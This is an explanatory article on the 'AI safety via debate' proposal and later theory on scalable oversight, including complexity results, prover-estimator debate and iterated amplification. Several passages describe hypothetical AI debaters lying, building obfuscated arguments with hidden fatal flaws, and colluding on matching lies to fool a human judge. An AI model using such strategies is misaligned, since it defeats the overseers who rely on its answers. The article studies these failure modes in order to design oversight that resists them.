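# "AI safety via debate": the 2018 proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei

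## What did the paper propose?

"AI safety via debate" proposes a way to train AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people training them. Two AI systems answer the same question and then argue about their answers in front of a human judge, who picks a winner, and training rewards the systems for winning. The hope is that the surest way to win is to be right, so that a person who could not have worked out the answer alone can still reward the system that did.

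Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while all three worked at OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. They posted the paper on 2 May 2018, OpenAI published a blog post about it the next day, and a revised version followed on 22 October. Reporters liked the image of a machine arguing with itself, and MIT Technology Review used it for the headline of *How can we be sure AI will behave?* The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Debate Game teaches you and your friends how to lie* (2018) described the work as a game that teaches machines to lie, which is roughly the opposite of its purpose. Dario Amodei now runs the AI company Anthropic, and Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. Geoffrey Irving is chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation working on how to make superintelligent AI do what people want.

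### Supervision by human preference

In 2018, researchers had two main ways to train a machine-learning system to do a task the way people wanted. People could demonstrate the task for the system to imitate or, if they couldn't do it themselves, they could often still judge attempts at it. Christiano and several co-authors had used such judgments in 2017 to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, even though the people judging it couldn't have controlled its joints by hand. The judges watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one, a second model learned to predict their picks, and the robot learned from those predictions.

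That method depends on the person's judgment. If an answer contains a mistake the person can't see, they mark it as good, and training pushes the system towards more answers like it. OpenAI's blog post *AI safety via debate* (2018) gave the examples of a system working in computer security and one coordinating a large fleet of industrial robots, where a human observer may be unable to tell whether a given action was sensible. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for the supervisor to check directly.

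The problem can also arise without a superhuman machine. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving mentioned an experiment in which researchers sent employers pairs of identical résumés, one under a white-sounding name and one under a black-sounding name. The résumés with white-sounding names got significantly more callbacks. A system that learned from those employers' choices would learn the bias too. The same employers might have judged better if reminded to ignore the name and look at the education, and an AI system could supply that reminder. The 2019 article *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* says more generally that asking people whether they prefer A or B may give less accurate answers than asking which they prefer in light of some argument.

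Irving and colleagues ordered tasks by how much help the supervisor needs. The easiest are tasks that people can demonstrate. Next are tasks that people can only judge, as when someone who can't do a flip can still tell a graceful one from a bad one. In harder tasks, an answer can look fine but have a flaw that people see only when somebody points it out. The alleged flaw may also be bogus in a way that people can't see without help, so somebody has to point out what is wrong with the objection. This can continue through further rounds of objections, with no obvious limit.

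Irving told the Future of Life Institute that adding a module to explain an AI's answers, then another to explain the explanations, looked to him for a long time like piling up "ridiculous epicycles". He had come to the problem through iterated amplification, Christiano's method of having a human split a hard question into easier ones for an AI. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, changed his mind. If each new module looks for flaws in what the last one produced, the whole stack becomes a game between two opponents, and machine learning had just become very good at such games.

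### The rules, and what they have to deliver

The simplest version of the game has five rules.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is exactly the other's loss, and each debater maximises its own chance of winning.

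The question could be whether to interview a job applicant, with the résumé attached. The judge gets instructions in ordinary language, such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true ..."

The fifth rule makes the debate zero-sum, so the debaters can't both win. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but thought this would make matters worse. Nobody has a definition of honesty to base the reward on, so two debaters with a shared interest could tell matching lies and both be rewarded. When the debaters, whom the paper calls Alice and Bob, have opposed interests, Bob has a reason to expose Alice's lies.

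Training works by self-play, in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself. Since Alice and Bob can be the same network, they are evenly matched, and each faces a harder opponent as it improves. To save human time, a model trained to predict human verdicts would judge most of the debates. Irving told 80,000 Hours that a Go program trained against an opponent of fixed strength soon learns to exploit that opponent's weaknesses, and then loses badly to a strong player. Self-play avoids this problem because the opponent keeps improving. However, the judge may not improve, and a debater can also learn bad habits from a weak judge.

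The proposal rests on the paper's central claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues acknowledge that whether this is true in any given setting is an empirical question. If it is true, they hope for three further things.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei hope that in every equilibrium of the debate game, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, each looking for details and counterarguments that the other has missed. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither debater can gain by changing only its own.

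The proposal also depends on self-play finding something close to an honest equilibrium and staying near it. No theory guaranteed this in 2018. The paper describes a cycle that could prevent it. Both debaters learn to be honest and, with no lies left to refute, forget how to refute them. One then goes back to lying and wins for a while. Training against a pool of older opponents sometimes breaks such cycles. The first AlphaGo used such a pool, though its successors worked without one.

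The resulting systems also have to be about as capable as systems trained without safety measures, because otherwise developers will prefer the unsafe ones. The paper has a reasonable case that debate can meet this requirement, since debate changes the training signal and doesn't restrict how anyone builds the network. However, OpenAI conceded that debaters need more computation than systems trained to give an answer directly.

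### Alaska or Bali

The paper's worked example is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska, but the judge can't tell from that answer alone whether somewhere better exists. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and he would win if the debate ended there.

Suppose the judge can correctly rank any two destinations once somebody names them. If Alice opens with anything short of the best place in the world, Bob can name a better one and win, so her only winning opening is the best place. A judge who can only compare pairs can therefore find the best of thousands of destinations after hearing two names.

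Real judges overlook things, though. Alice next argues that the traveller can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. The judge hadn't thought about passports and now favours Alaska again. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the judge returns to Bali. The judge could have felt quite sure after Bob's first statement, and again after Alice's reply, while missing an important fact each time. So the debate continues even if the judge feels sure, and ends when a debater resigns because they no longer expect another statement to change the judge's mind.

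The debaters in this exchange follow a single line of argument to its end, without discussing Bali's beaches or Alaska's mild summers. For that to work, the judge has to accept that a debater only needs to refute one of the opponent's points and can leave the others unanswered. Human debaters would find this convention strange, because in competitive debating an unanswered argument counts against you.

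The example doesn't quite show how skilled debaters would play. In *AI Safety via Debate*, a LessWrong discussion thread about the paper, Wei Dai wondered why Alice would bring up the passport at all, knowing that Bob had a strong reply. Irving agreed that the example was "overly simple".

Suppose that Alice, on hearing Bali, thinks of somewhere better and says Hawaii. Under the paper's rules she loses, because Bali was a sufficient rebuttal to Alaska and switching her answer counts as admitting defeat. Gordon Worley, who was working on a rival proposal, objected within about a week of the release that in an important sense both sides lose, because one debater found a better answer and the rules prevented a move to it.

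Irving, Christiano and Amodei had partly anticipated this objection. They grant that the rule is unnatural for people, who learn from each other as they talk, but say they are describing the end of training, when both debaters already use the best arguments available. A fully trained Alice would have opened with Hawaii. This reply is stronger than Worley allowed. He thought debate would need a larger process that changes the agents between rounds, and self-play does this. If Alice loses with Alaska, she becomes more likely to open with Hawaii next time. But the reply doesn't cover debaters that play imperfectly, as every debater anyone actually builds will. If such a debater discovers halfway through that its answer is second-best, it has every incentive to keep defending it.

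### Why one line of argument might be enough

The judge in the vacation debate hears only four of the vast number of statements that the debaters could have made. Irving and colleagues argue by analogy with Go that those four can be enough to settle the debate. A novice who sees a move recommended by AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, can't tell whether it's good. But if a second copy of AlphaZero gives the best countermove, the first copy counters that, and the two continue to the end of the game, the novice can count up the score.

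Whether the opening move was right depends on the entire tree of possible continuations. If the player to move has ten sensible options at each of six turns, there are a million possible games, and the novice watches one. That game carries information about the others because, at every turn, the player to move passed over the branches that looked worse for its own side. If both play perfectly, neither could have done better by choosing differently, so the result is the value of the whole tree. The novice can learn very little from a game between beginners.

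Debate puts statements in place of moves. Long arguments are long mostly because they branch, and a debate goes down only one branch, so it can be short. (The paper makes this precise for idealised players with a theorem about PSPACE, a large class of problems in complexity theory.)

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate? (2019)* accepts that a two-player zero-sum game such as Go can be seen as a debate about who wins it, but points out that few problems come in that form. Debate has to turn the problem into a game, and it uses a person's opinion where Go has a scoring rule. AlphaZero's record is good evidence that self-play produces players who are very good at winning, but it leaves open whether the statements that win over a human judge are true.

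### Using the system afterwards

After training, the system can answer questions without holding a debate. A debater's opening move is its answer, and if training has worked, that answer would survive an attack, so the user can simply accept it. Irving described more cautious options to the Future of Life Institute. The system could simulate a thousand debates before settling on an answer, with the learned model of the judge deciding each one. For a very important question, the user could act as judge and explore a few of the debates to learn the reasons for the answer.

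The debaters' opening answers can also be long. If someone asks for a book on some subject, each debater writes one, and they then argue about which is better. If Alice has hidden a subtle, malicious argument in the middle of her 300 pages, Bob can point to the passage, so the judge doesn't have to read either book in full. If the system has to take a series of actions in the world, training uses one debate per action.

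### Agreement and ignorance

The two debaters, Alice and Bob, choose what to argue for and may choose the same answer, unlike a trial lawyer, who must argue for the client whatever the truth is. Irving and colleagues count this among their reasons for optimism, since neither debater is assigned to fool the judge. The liar that The Next Web described came from a demonstration with pictures of cats and dogs, which forced one player to lie as a test. They also propose that the judge punish a misleading statement once the other debater exposes it, even if the original question then goes unanswered. Still, allowing debaters to be honest doesn't give them an incentive to be. If some lie wins more often than the truth, training will tend to find it, so the proposal depends on its central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

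If the paper's central claim holds, the most likely debate is one where both sides give the same true answer. Wei Dai asked what the two sides would then argue about. Irving replied in the *AI Safety via Debate* thread that once both have given the same true answer, the structure of the rest of the game doesn't matter. The important question is whether, when both are slightly wrong, one debater gains by correcting the error, or agreement acts as an attractor, so that each prefers to match the other's mistake.

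He didn't claim to know, and said the question needed a lot more thought and experiment. In a zero-sum game where a tie is worth half a win, a debater gains by breaking the tie with a correction only if the judge sides with the correction more than half the time. If an error is too subtle for that, both debaters will endorse it and it will stand. Irving, Christiano and Amodei hoped that debaters near the equilibrium would sometimes miss arguments but would not try to mislead, and they called this hope "far from a solid argument".

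Some questions will be too hard to settle in a debate of reasonable length. For these, Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater that admits ignorance, but only if it can defend the admission, because debate would be useless if claiming ignorance always won. For example, one debater, Alice, might say that Alaska and Bali are too different to rank as vacation destinations. To beat her, her opponent Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that the judge thinks no advantage of Alaska offsets.

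In a clearer example, the question is who wins from some position in a game, and the debate allows 100 moves. Alice says the game will take too long to settle in 100 moves. They then play, with Bob trying to win within the limit and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins in time, the question was answerable. If he doesn't, Alice has shown that the result depends on lines of play too long for the debate to reach.

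Anyone can see when debaters plead ignorance too often to be useful, but pleading it too rarely can go unnoticed. If Alice confidently answers a question that deserved an "I don't know", and Bob can't find a way to win by pointing that out, the debate looks ordinary to the judge.

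## How could a limited judge decide questions it cannot answer?

The main theoretical argument for debate comes from computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a simple computer program and worked out which questions a debate could then settle. With perfect debaters, the program can settle far harder questions than it could answer alone.

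### From answering to judging

The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. For example, P includes the question of whether a given number is prime. A method that takes twice as many steps for every extra symbol isn't polynomial, and soon takes too long to be practical as questions get longer.

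NP contains the questions for which a computer can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time, even if finding the proof takes far longer. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Suppose your boss at Meta asks you to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups. But if somebody hands you the 300 names, you only have to look up 44,850 pairs. Fortnow and most of his colleagues believe that NP is larger than P, but nobody has proved it.

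In the 2018 paper, the judge is a polynomial-time program called H, which outputs true or false. If H must answer a question q alone, it can decide only questions in P. Irving and colleagues compare this to supervised learning, where a system learns from answers that people supply. If Alice can give H evidence x to check, the answer is yes when H(q, x) is true for some x. This setup covers questions in NP and resembles reinforcement learning, where a system makes attempts and people reward the good ones.

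Now let Bob reply to x with a statement y. The answer is yes when there is some x for which H(q, x, y) is true for all y. For example, the question could be whether a particular user belongs to one of the largest groups of mutual friends on Facebook. Alice names a group that includes the user. Her list doesn't prove that no larger group exists, so Bob tries to name one. If a perfect Bob can't, Alice is right. The judge still only looks up friendships and counts names.

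Each further statement adds another "for some" or "for all". The resulting classes form the polynomial hierarchy, with one level for each fixed number of statements. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Such a computer may run for exponentially many steps because it can reuse its memory. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and simulating a physical system for an exponentially long time if the description of its state stays reasonably short.

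Theorem 1 of the paper is that, for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomially many statements solves the problem. The proof uses a standard result that every PSPACE problem has a polynomial-time function H such that the answer to a question q is yes exactly when, for some x₀, for all x₁, for some x₂ and so on, H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) is true. Let Alice choose the "for some" values and Bob the "for all" values, with Alice winning if H is true. Alice can make H true whatever Bob chooses if the answer is yes, and Bob can make it false whatever Alice chooses if the answer is no. So when both play optimally, Alice wins exactly when the answer is yes.

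*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the mathematics behind the proposal to work on "alternating" machines that Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer published in 1981. Irving, Christiano and Amodei applied it to training AI systems. They called the complexity arguments "analogies only", since they didn't expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. But they concluded from the theorem that, at least in principle, the judge's weakness need not limit what a system can learn to do.

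### Counting primes below 16

One of the paper's examples is counting the primes below some large number. Checking whether a single number is prime is easy, but there may be exponentially many numbers to check. In a small version, Alice falsely claims that there are 7 primes below 16, when there are 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). At each turn she must split her count between the lower and upper halves of the range, and Bob picks the half where she is lying.

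| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her split | True split | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 4 + 2 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 | 15 |

Alice now has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge sees that it is 3 times 5, and Bob wins. Alice could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but her numbers have to add up, so her count for at least one half is false at every turn. If she had said 6 at the start and told the truth afterwards, Bob would have had no false count to pick.

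The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether one number is prime. Doubling the range adds one turn, so for numbers of up to 100 bits the debate takes 100 turns, while checking every number would take about 10³⁰ tests. But Bob has to know which half has the false count each time, so he has to be able to count primes himself.

### What the theorem takes for granted

Theorem 1 assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, a judge who never errs, and questions that involve no randomness. Real judges err, and only experiments can show how much damage that does. Most of the later theory is about the other two assumptions.

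Irving and colleagues saw the difficulty with randomness themselves. Suppose the question is how a storm will develop, and the simulation involves chance at every step. As with the primes, Alice could state the weather halfway through, Bob could pick the half he disputes, and they could continue down to a single step. But Alice chooses how each chance event turns out, so she can describe a sequence in which every step is plausible but the whole is extremely unlikely, like a coin landing heads a hundred times. Bob will find no single step to object to.

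The theorem still holds if the question fixes all the random numbers in advance, but Irving and colleagues doubted that real systems could learn to play that version, especially when small changes have large effects. Bob could instead show the judge another plausible run with a different outcome, but a dishonest Bob could do the same to discredit a typical run. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

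Wei Dai raised another difficulty in 2018, about the length of statements. The theorem allows their length to grow polynomially with the length of the question, but the paper recommends short statements for safety, because a single short sentence is unlikely to manipulate a judge into doing something dangerous. If statements have a fixed maximum length, the number of rounds has to grow instead, and an answer as long as a novel or a computer program might need an impractical number of rounds. Limiting the rounds as well would favour answers with short justifications. Debaters who write software might make it fast and compact, because those qualities are easy to argue about, and neglect its design.

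Irving agreed that this bias exists, but said one could also describe it as a bias towards answers that people can be confident of. He thought the important question was whether short debates would produce misleading answers or just less precise ones, including "I don't know." Nobody has settled that in general, and the theorem can't settle it because it puts no fixed limit on the statements or the rounds.

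### Flaws that nobody can find

The assumption of unlimited computing power has caused the most trouble. If Bob knows that Alice's total is wrong but can't count the primes in either half, he can only guess which half she lied about.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that human debaters ran into the same problem. When people debated physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is false, but neither has enough computing power to find the flaw.

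One simple illustration uses RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number. A quick test proves that it isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. The dishonest debater insists that it is prime, arguing that it has no factors below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the honest debater's proof contains a mistake somewhere. The two arguments look much alike to the judge, because almost any step the judge checks in either one will be correct.

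Barnes and Christiano didn't think this particular trick would work in practice, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard, so a failure to find factors proves little. But they constructed obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and knew of no feature that reliably identified them. To make such an argument, a dishonest debater keeps defending subclaims that have about an even chance of being true even if the main answer is wrong. After enough of these, the debater has probably been allowed to assume several false things, without knowing which ones are false.

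Barnes and Christiano concluded that, if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, people can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that may use random numbers. A single system that offers a proof to a judge can already settle about the same range of questions, so the limit removes most of what Theorem 1 seemed to offer.

### Writing out the whole argument

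*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by requiring Alice to write out her entire argument. Bob then points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The paper treats human judgment as a black box that the debaters and the judge can query but not inspect.

One of their examples is a review of whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice lists the studies she finds, with the passages that justify including or excluding each one. Suppose she excludes a study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would see a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, human raters look at that study. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

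The protocol also stops Alice from choosing random numbers that suit her, because both debaters contribute to each one. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is, provided that small changes in how people would answer cause only proportionately small changes in the final result.

The protocol guarantees that, on every question it covers, the honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. If the human answers involve chance, the honest debater wins at least three times in five, and repeating the debate improves the odds. But the protocol covers only questions for which Alice can write down a full argument that people could check given enough time. A system that writes software, for example, would have to explain how and why every piece of its code works before Bob raised any objections.

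A judge doesn't always need a second debater. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any PSPACE problem. That result requires an exact mathematical definition of the problem and fails when the judge has to consult a black box, so Brown-Cohen and his co-authors needed competition. However, *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives single-prover protocols for some problems that depend on human judgment, including those whose outcome doesn't change if a small fraction of the human answers are wrong.

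### Betting on the weak spot

Writing everything down gives up the main attraction of debate, which is that the debaters can focus on one disputed point and ignore the rest. The prover-estimator protocol, first published in 2025, restores this. In the revised version (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*), Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong and says whether that estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

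Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice is rewarded only to the extent that she can show his estimates are wrong, and she will probably pick a true subclaim, where he was off by just 10 percentage points. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his error falls to about 1 point. So she gains almost nothing from a flaw she can't find.

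However, Bob can defeat a true argument by giving low probabilities to many of its subclaims. Alice therefore needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in those probabilities. If a true claim has no stable argument, the protocol rejects it. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors accept this because the protocol provides no way to distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones.

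An honest Alice wins against any Bob if she has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it. The protection against a dishonest Alice is weaker than in doubly-efficient debate. For any strategy she commits to, some Bob with moderately more computing power can keep her rewards low, but only on average across many questions, and he may need a different strategy for each of hers. His work also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so that number has to stay small. In the 2025 version, the definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and are co-authors of the revision.

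### Many weak pieces of evidence

Some answers rest on many pieces of weak evidence, which are hard to handle in a debate that follows one line of argument. Irving and colleagues suggested that one debater summarise the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. They thought this would work perfectly if the pieces add up, but weren't sure about other cases. They also wanted debaters to state their confidence in each point, so that a debater could attack an opponent's weak point only if the opponent had overstated it.

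Wei Dai replied that even an honest, well-calibrated Alice will be overconfident about some points and underconfident about others. Bob can choose half of her points, spend twice as long on each as she did, and attack the one she overstated most. Answers that need many weak pieces of evidence would then lose to answers that don't. Christiano was fairly optimistic that some mechanism could fix this.

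In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that handles a very similar case. Alice claims that most of the 99 published papers on some subject support a statistical assumption, and lists 66 that she says do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Bob picks one of the 66 at random, which gives him at least a one in four chance of catching her. He doesn't need to know which papers she has misrepresented, so she can't defeat him by hiding the flaw.

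If Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, one mistake would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. The rules let him object that her argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses. Li and colleagues think this is reasonable, since people should distrust an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgments and fails if one of them is wrong.

They measure sensitivity with a number that is 4 in the 66-paper case, matching Bob's one-in-four chance. If Alice has to defend each subclaim with subclaims of its own, the chances multiply. With three levels and a sensitivity of 4 at each, a single run has at least a 1-in-64 chance of catching a false claim, so 200 runs would catch it about 96% of the time. With 99 subclaims at each split, checking everything would mean looking at 970,299 items.

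The protocol covers the same problems as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantee applies to each individual question. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do substantially better on these problems. To do substantially better, researchers would have to exploit some structure in how people judge, and it isn't clear what that structure could be.

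This answers much of Wei Dai's objection. A large body of weak evidence with a comfortable majority is now easy to handle, while a long proof in which every step must hold is hard. However, the guarantee for an honest Alice assumes that she is right about every paper. If she has misread one of the 66 and Bob knows which, he can pick it and win even though her overall claim is true, which is the cherry-picking Wei Dai described. Choosing the paper at random would expose her mistake only one time in 66.

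### Reading and learning

Human time is scarce, so it also matters how much of a debate the judge has to read. In February 2026, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that for any problem debate can decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the input in bits. Alice writes out every step of the check the judge would otherwise have made, and Bob points to one step. The judge reads Bob's pointer and three more bits.

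For an input of a million bits, they estimate that the judge reads about 20 bits. That is close to the minimum for a question where every bit matters. A more complicated check requires more reading, about 43 bits if it has a trillion steps. But the proof again assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so it offers no protection against obfuscated arguments.

In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues argued in November 2026 that work of this kind has largely ignored learning. The theorems assume debaters who already know how the judge decides, but debaters in training have to work that out one verdict at a time, and they may be unable to find a winning strategy even if one exists. Lechner and colleagues constructed cases where opposed debaters can't learn the right answers, but cooperating debaters can learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.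 The 2018 paper ruled out cooperation because the debaters might agree on matching lies. Lechner and colleagues avoid this by assuming that cooperating debaters are trying to get the answers right, which is what debate was supposed to make them do.

They also studied what happens when the judge sometimes gives the wrong verdict. In ordinary online learning, where the system receives the correct answer after each attempt, a few wrong labels cause roughly the same number of extra mistakes in the long run. In debate, the system receives only the verdict. For some problems, each wrong verdict can cause many mistakes, so the trained system may be wrong far more often than its judge.

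## How is debate related to iterated amplification?

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to better understand an older proposal, iterated amplification. Both methods are meant for questions that a person can't answer or check alone, but amplification gives the person copies of one AI system, each answering a smaller question, instead of two opponents debating each other.

### Splitting a question into smaller ones

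Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) described iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, five months after the debate paper. One of their examples is a choice between two designs for a public transit system. A person comparing the designs unaided may judge badly, and it could take ten years to see how well a system works. So the person asks an AI which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each, then weighs the answers and picks a design. The researchers then train the AI to give the same verdict when asked the original question.

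At first the AI answers at random, so its help is useless. But the person can answer the easiest questions alone, and the AI learns to copy those answers. With the AI's help on easy questions, the person can answer slightly harder ones, and the AI learns those answers too. This works as long as a person with several copies of the AI does at least a little better than one copy alone. If all goes well, the AI ends up approximating what an exponentially large team of people could work out together, though it may use quite different steps.

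Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems, with a hand-written program in place of the person. In one problem, the AI is given a rule for rearranging 64 items and has to say where an item ends up after up to 63 applications of the rule. For 40 applications, the program asks the AI where the item is after 20, then where an item starting from that position would be after another 20. The program can look up the effect of a single application, so it can work out two or three applications without the AI. The AI learns those cases first, then moves on to more applications.

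The AI learned all five tasks almost as fast as a system trained on correct answers. The program had to demonstrate between 6,000 and 24,000 splits per task, while ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers. However, each task came with a known way of splitting it, so the results don't show whether people can split interesting real-world questions, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledged.

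### Matching the parts

Irving and colleagues divide amplification into three modules. A Questioner breaks the question into subquestions, an Answerer answers them, and a Checker combines the answers. The Answerer corresponds to one debater and the Checker to the judge. The Questioner corresponds to the opposing debater, since both decide what to examine next. However, the Questioner learns to imitate the subquestions people ask, while the opposing debater learns to say whatever will defeat the answer.

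Irving gave the Future of Life Institute an example based on the résumé experiment. Suppose the people assessing a job applicant don't want to be racist, but it never occurs to them that they might be. They split the question into smaller ones but never ask whether the applicant's name has influenced them. A Questioner that imitates them won't ask either, so their bias affects the answers. In a debate, the opponent can win by pointing out the bias. So ordinary amplification, unlike debate, needs a person to think of the question that would expose the error.

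Irving wasn't confident that people could learn to split questions completely enough. He said that Christiano and the researcher Andreas Stuhlmüller leaned towards starting with a more general question, such as "What would be a good way to decide where to go on vacation?" In a debate, the first step can be to name a destination, such as Alaska or Bali, which Irving thought would be easier for the people involved.

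Amplification trains the AI on each answer separately, while debate trains it on a single verdict about the whole debate. Christiano and colleagues see the largest conceptual difference as who answers the subquestions. In amplification, an independent copy of the AI answers each one, while in debate the replies come from a debater trained to defend a particular answer to the original question, which may give it a reason to slant them.

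Developers could reduce most of these differences by changing either method. If they train the Questioner to expose inconsistencies in the Answerer's answers, amplification gains debate's self-play. If they train debaters on statements written by people, debate moves closer to amplification. Irving and colleagues also considered using a new pair of debaters at every step, so that the debater making Alice's seventh statement would have no reason to defend a lie in her second. But the judge would then have to score each statement, which may be much harder than scoring the whole debate. In Go, for example, an amateur can see who won without knowing which moves were mistakes.

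### Two definitions of PSPACE

Debate and amplification correspond to two definitions of PSPACE, the class of problems that debate can solve according to Theorem 1. Debate corresponds to the definition based on adversarial games of polynomial length, and amplification to the one based on recursion of polynomial depth, where recursion means solving a problem by first solving smaller versions of it. Irving and colleagues therefore expected the two methods to have similar capabilities, at least in theory.

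Amplification and debate can both be used to count the primes below 16. In amplification, the person asks how many primes there are from 0 to 7 and how many from 8 to 15, then adds the answers, 4 and 2. Each of those questions is split in the same way, and after four levels there are 16 questions, each about a single number. A debate follows only one branch of this tree of questions.

Amplification doesn't work through the whole tree during training either. The AI answers the subquestions itself, so each training example contains only one split.

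### Two moves or ten levels

Suppose there are 1,024 possible vacation destinations and a person can only compare two at a time. In amplification, the person asks for the best of the first 512 and the best of the other 512, then compares the two. Splitting each half the same way gives a tree with ten levels (2¹⁰ = 1,024) and 1,023 comparisons. In debate, one debater names a destination, such as Alaska, and the other names an alternative, such as Bali. Those two moves are enough, and would still be enough with a million destinations.

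Depth matters because errors accumulate. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, accuracy fell slightly with each level. If each comparison is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the best destination has about a 90% chance of winning all ten comparisons. The two-move debate requires only one comparison.

However, Bob chooses that comparison. If the judge gets 1% of pairs wrong, the judge would wrongly prefer about ten destinations to the best one, and Bob only has to find one of them. Alice could answer him in a longer debate, but two moves are sure to be enough only if the judge ranks every pair correctly.

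The saving also depends on the kind of question. One better destination is enough to refute "Alaska is the best", but no single example refutes a claim about a total or an average. To settle the average height of 1,024 people, the debaters would have to keep halving the group, which again takes ten levels. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that it would be "super embarrassing" if an elaborate safety scheme couldn't quickly answer such a simple question. His fix for averages was to pick one person at random and penalise the debater by the square of the difference between that person's height and the stated average. The debater's best strategy is then to state the true average straight away. He had only unresolved ideas for vaguer statistical judgments, such as a feeling that it will rain tomorrow.

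Short debates also need very strong debaters. Suppose there is exactly one black swan in the world and Alice says there are none. Bob can refute her in one move, but only if he can find the swan. Irving thought amplification's biggest advantage might be that the argument for it doesn't assume an opponent strong enough to search the whole tree in one move.

Debate loses its advantage in depth if developers train amplification's Questioner to win. It can then name Bali itself.

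### Does amplification need an expert?

Soon after the paper's release in May 2018, Wei Dai wrote that debate and iterated amplification seemed about equally difficult and faced many of the same problems. He asked which was likely to work better in practice. Irving replied in the *AI Safety via Debate* thread that it was too early to say.

Amplification seemed to have the advantage of being less adversarial than debate, because the AI copies answers instead of competing to have them chosen. Irving said that neither he nor Christiano was "happy to lean very hard" on this. A safety argument that depends on the AI learning by imitation can't rule out that some harmful system would score as well as a good one, and that training just happens not to find it.

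Christiano expected amplification to use reinforcement learning as well as imitation in the long run. Copying an expert exactly is usually harder than doing the expert's task, and an inexact copy can leave out the part that matters. For example, a robot that roughly copies the movements of someone picking up a glass may miss the glass. With reinforcement learning, the AI would propose two answers, a person would use the AI's answers to subquestions to pick the better one, and the AI would learn to give answers that people pick. This is very similar to debate, but the AI's answers to subquestions are judged in the same way as its main answer.

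Wei Dai wondered whether reinforcement learning would also let a less expert person supervise. Suppose the task is to design a strong cipher, and one subtask is to try to break a candidate. If the AI only imitates, the person seems to need to know how to split code-breaking into subtasks, and the AI would be limited to methods people already know. In debate, or in amplification with reinforcement learning, the judge only has to recognise a successful attack.

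Christiano didn't see why the person would have to be an expert. To solve any task, they could ask the AI for two solutions, generate a third at random, evaluate all three and keep the best. Repeating this many times does what reinforcement learning does, with roughly the same amount of computation.

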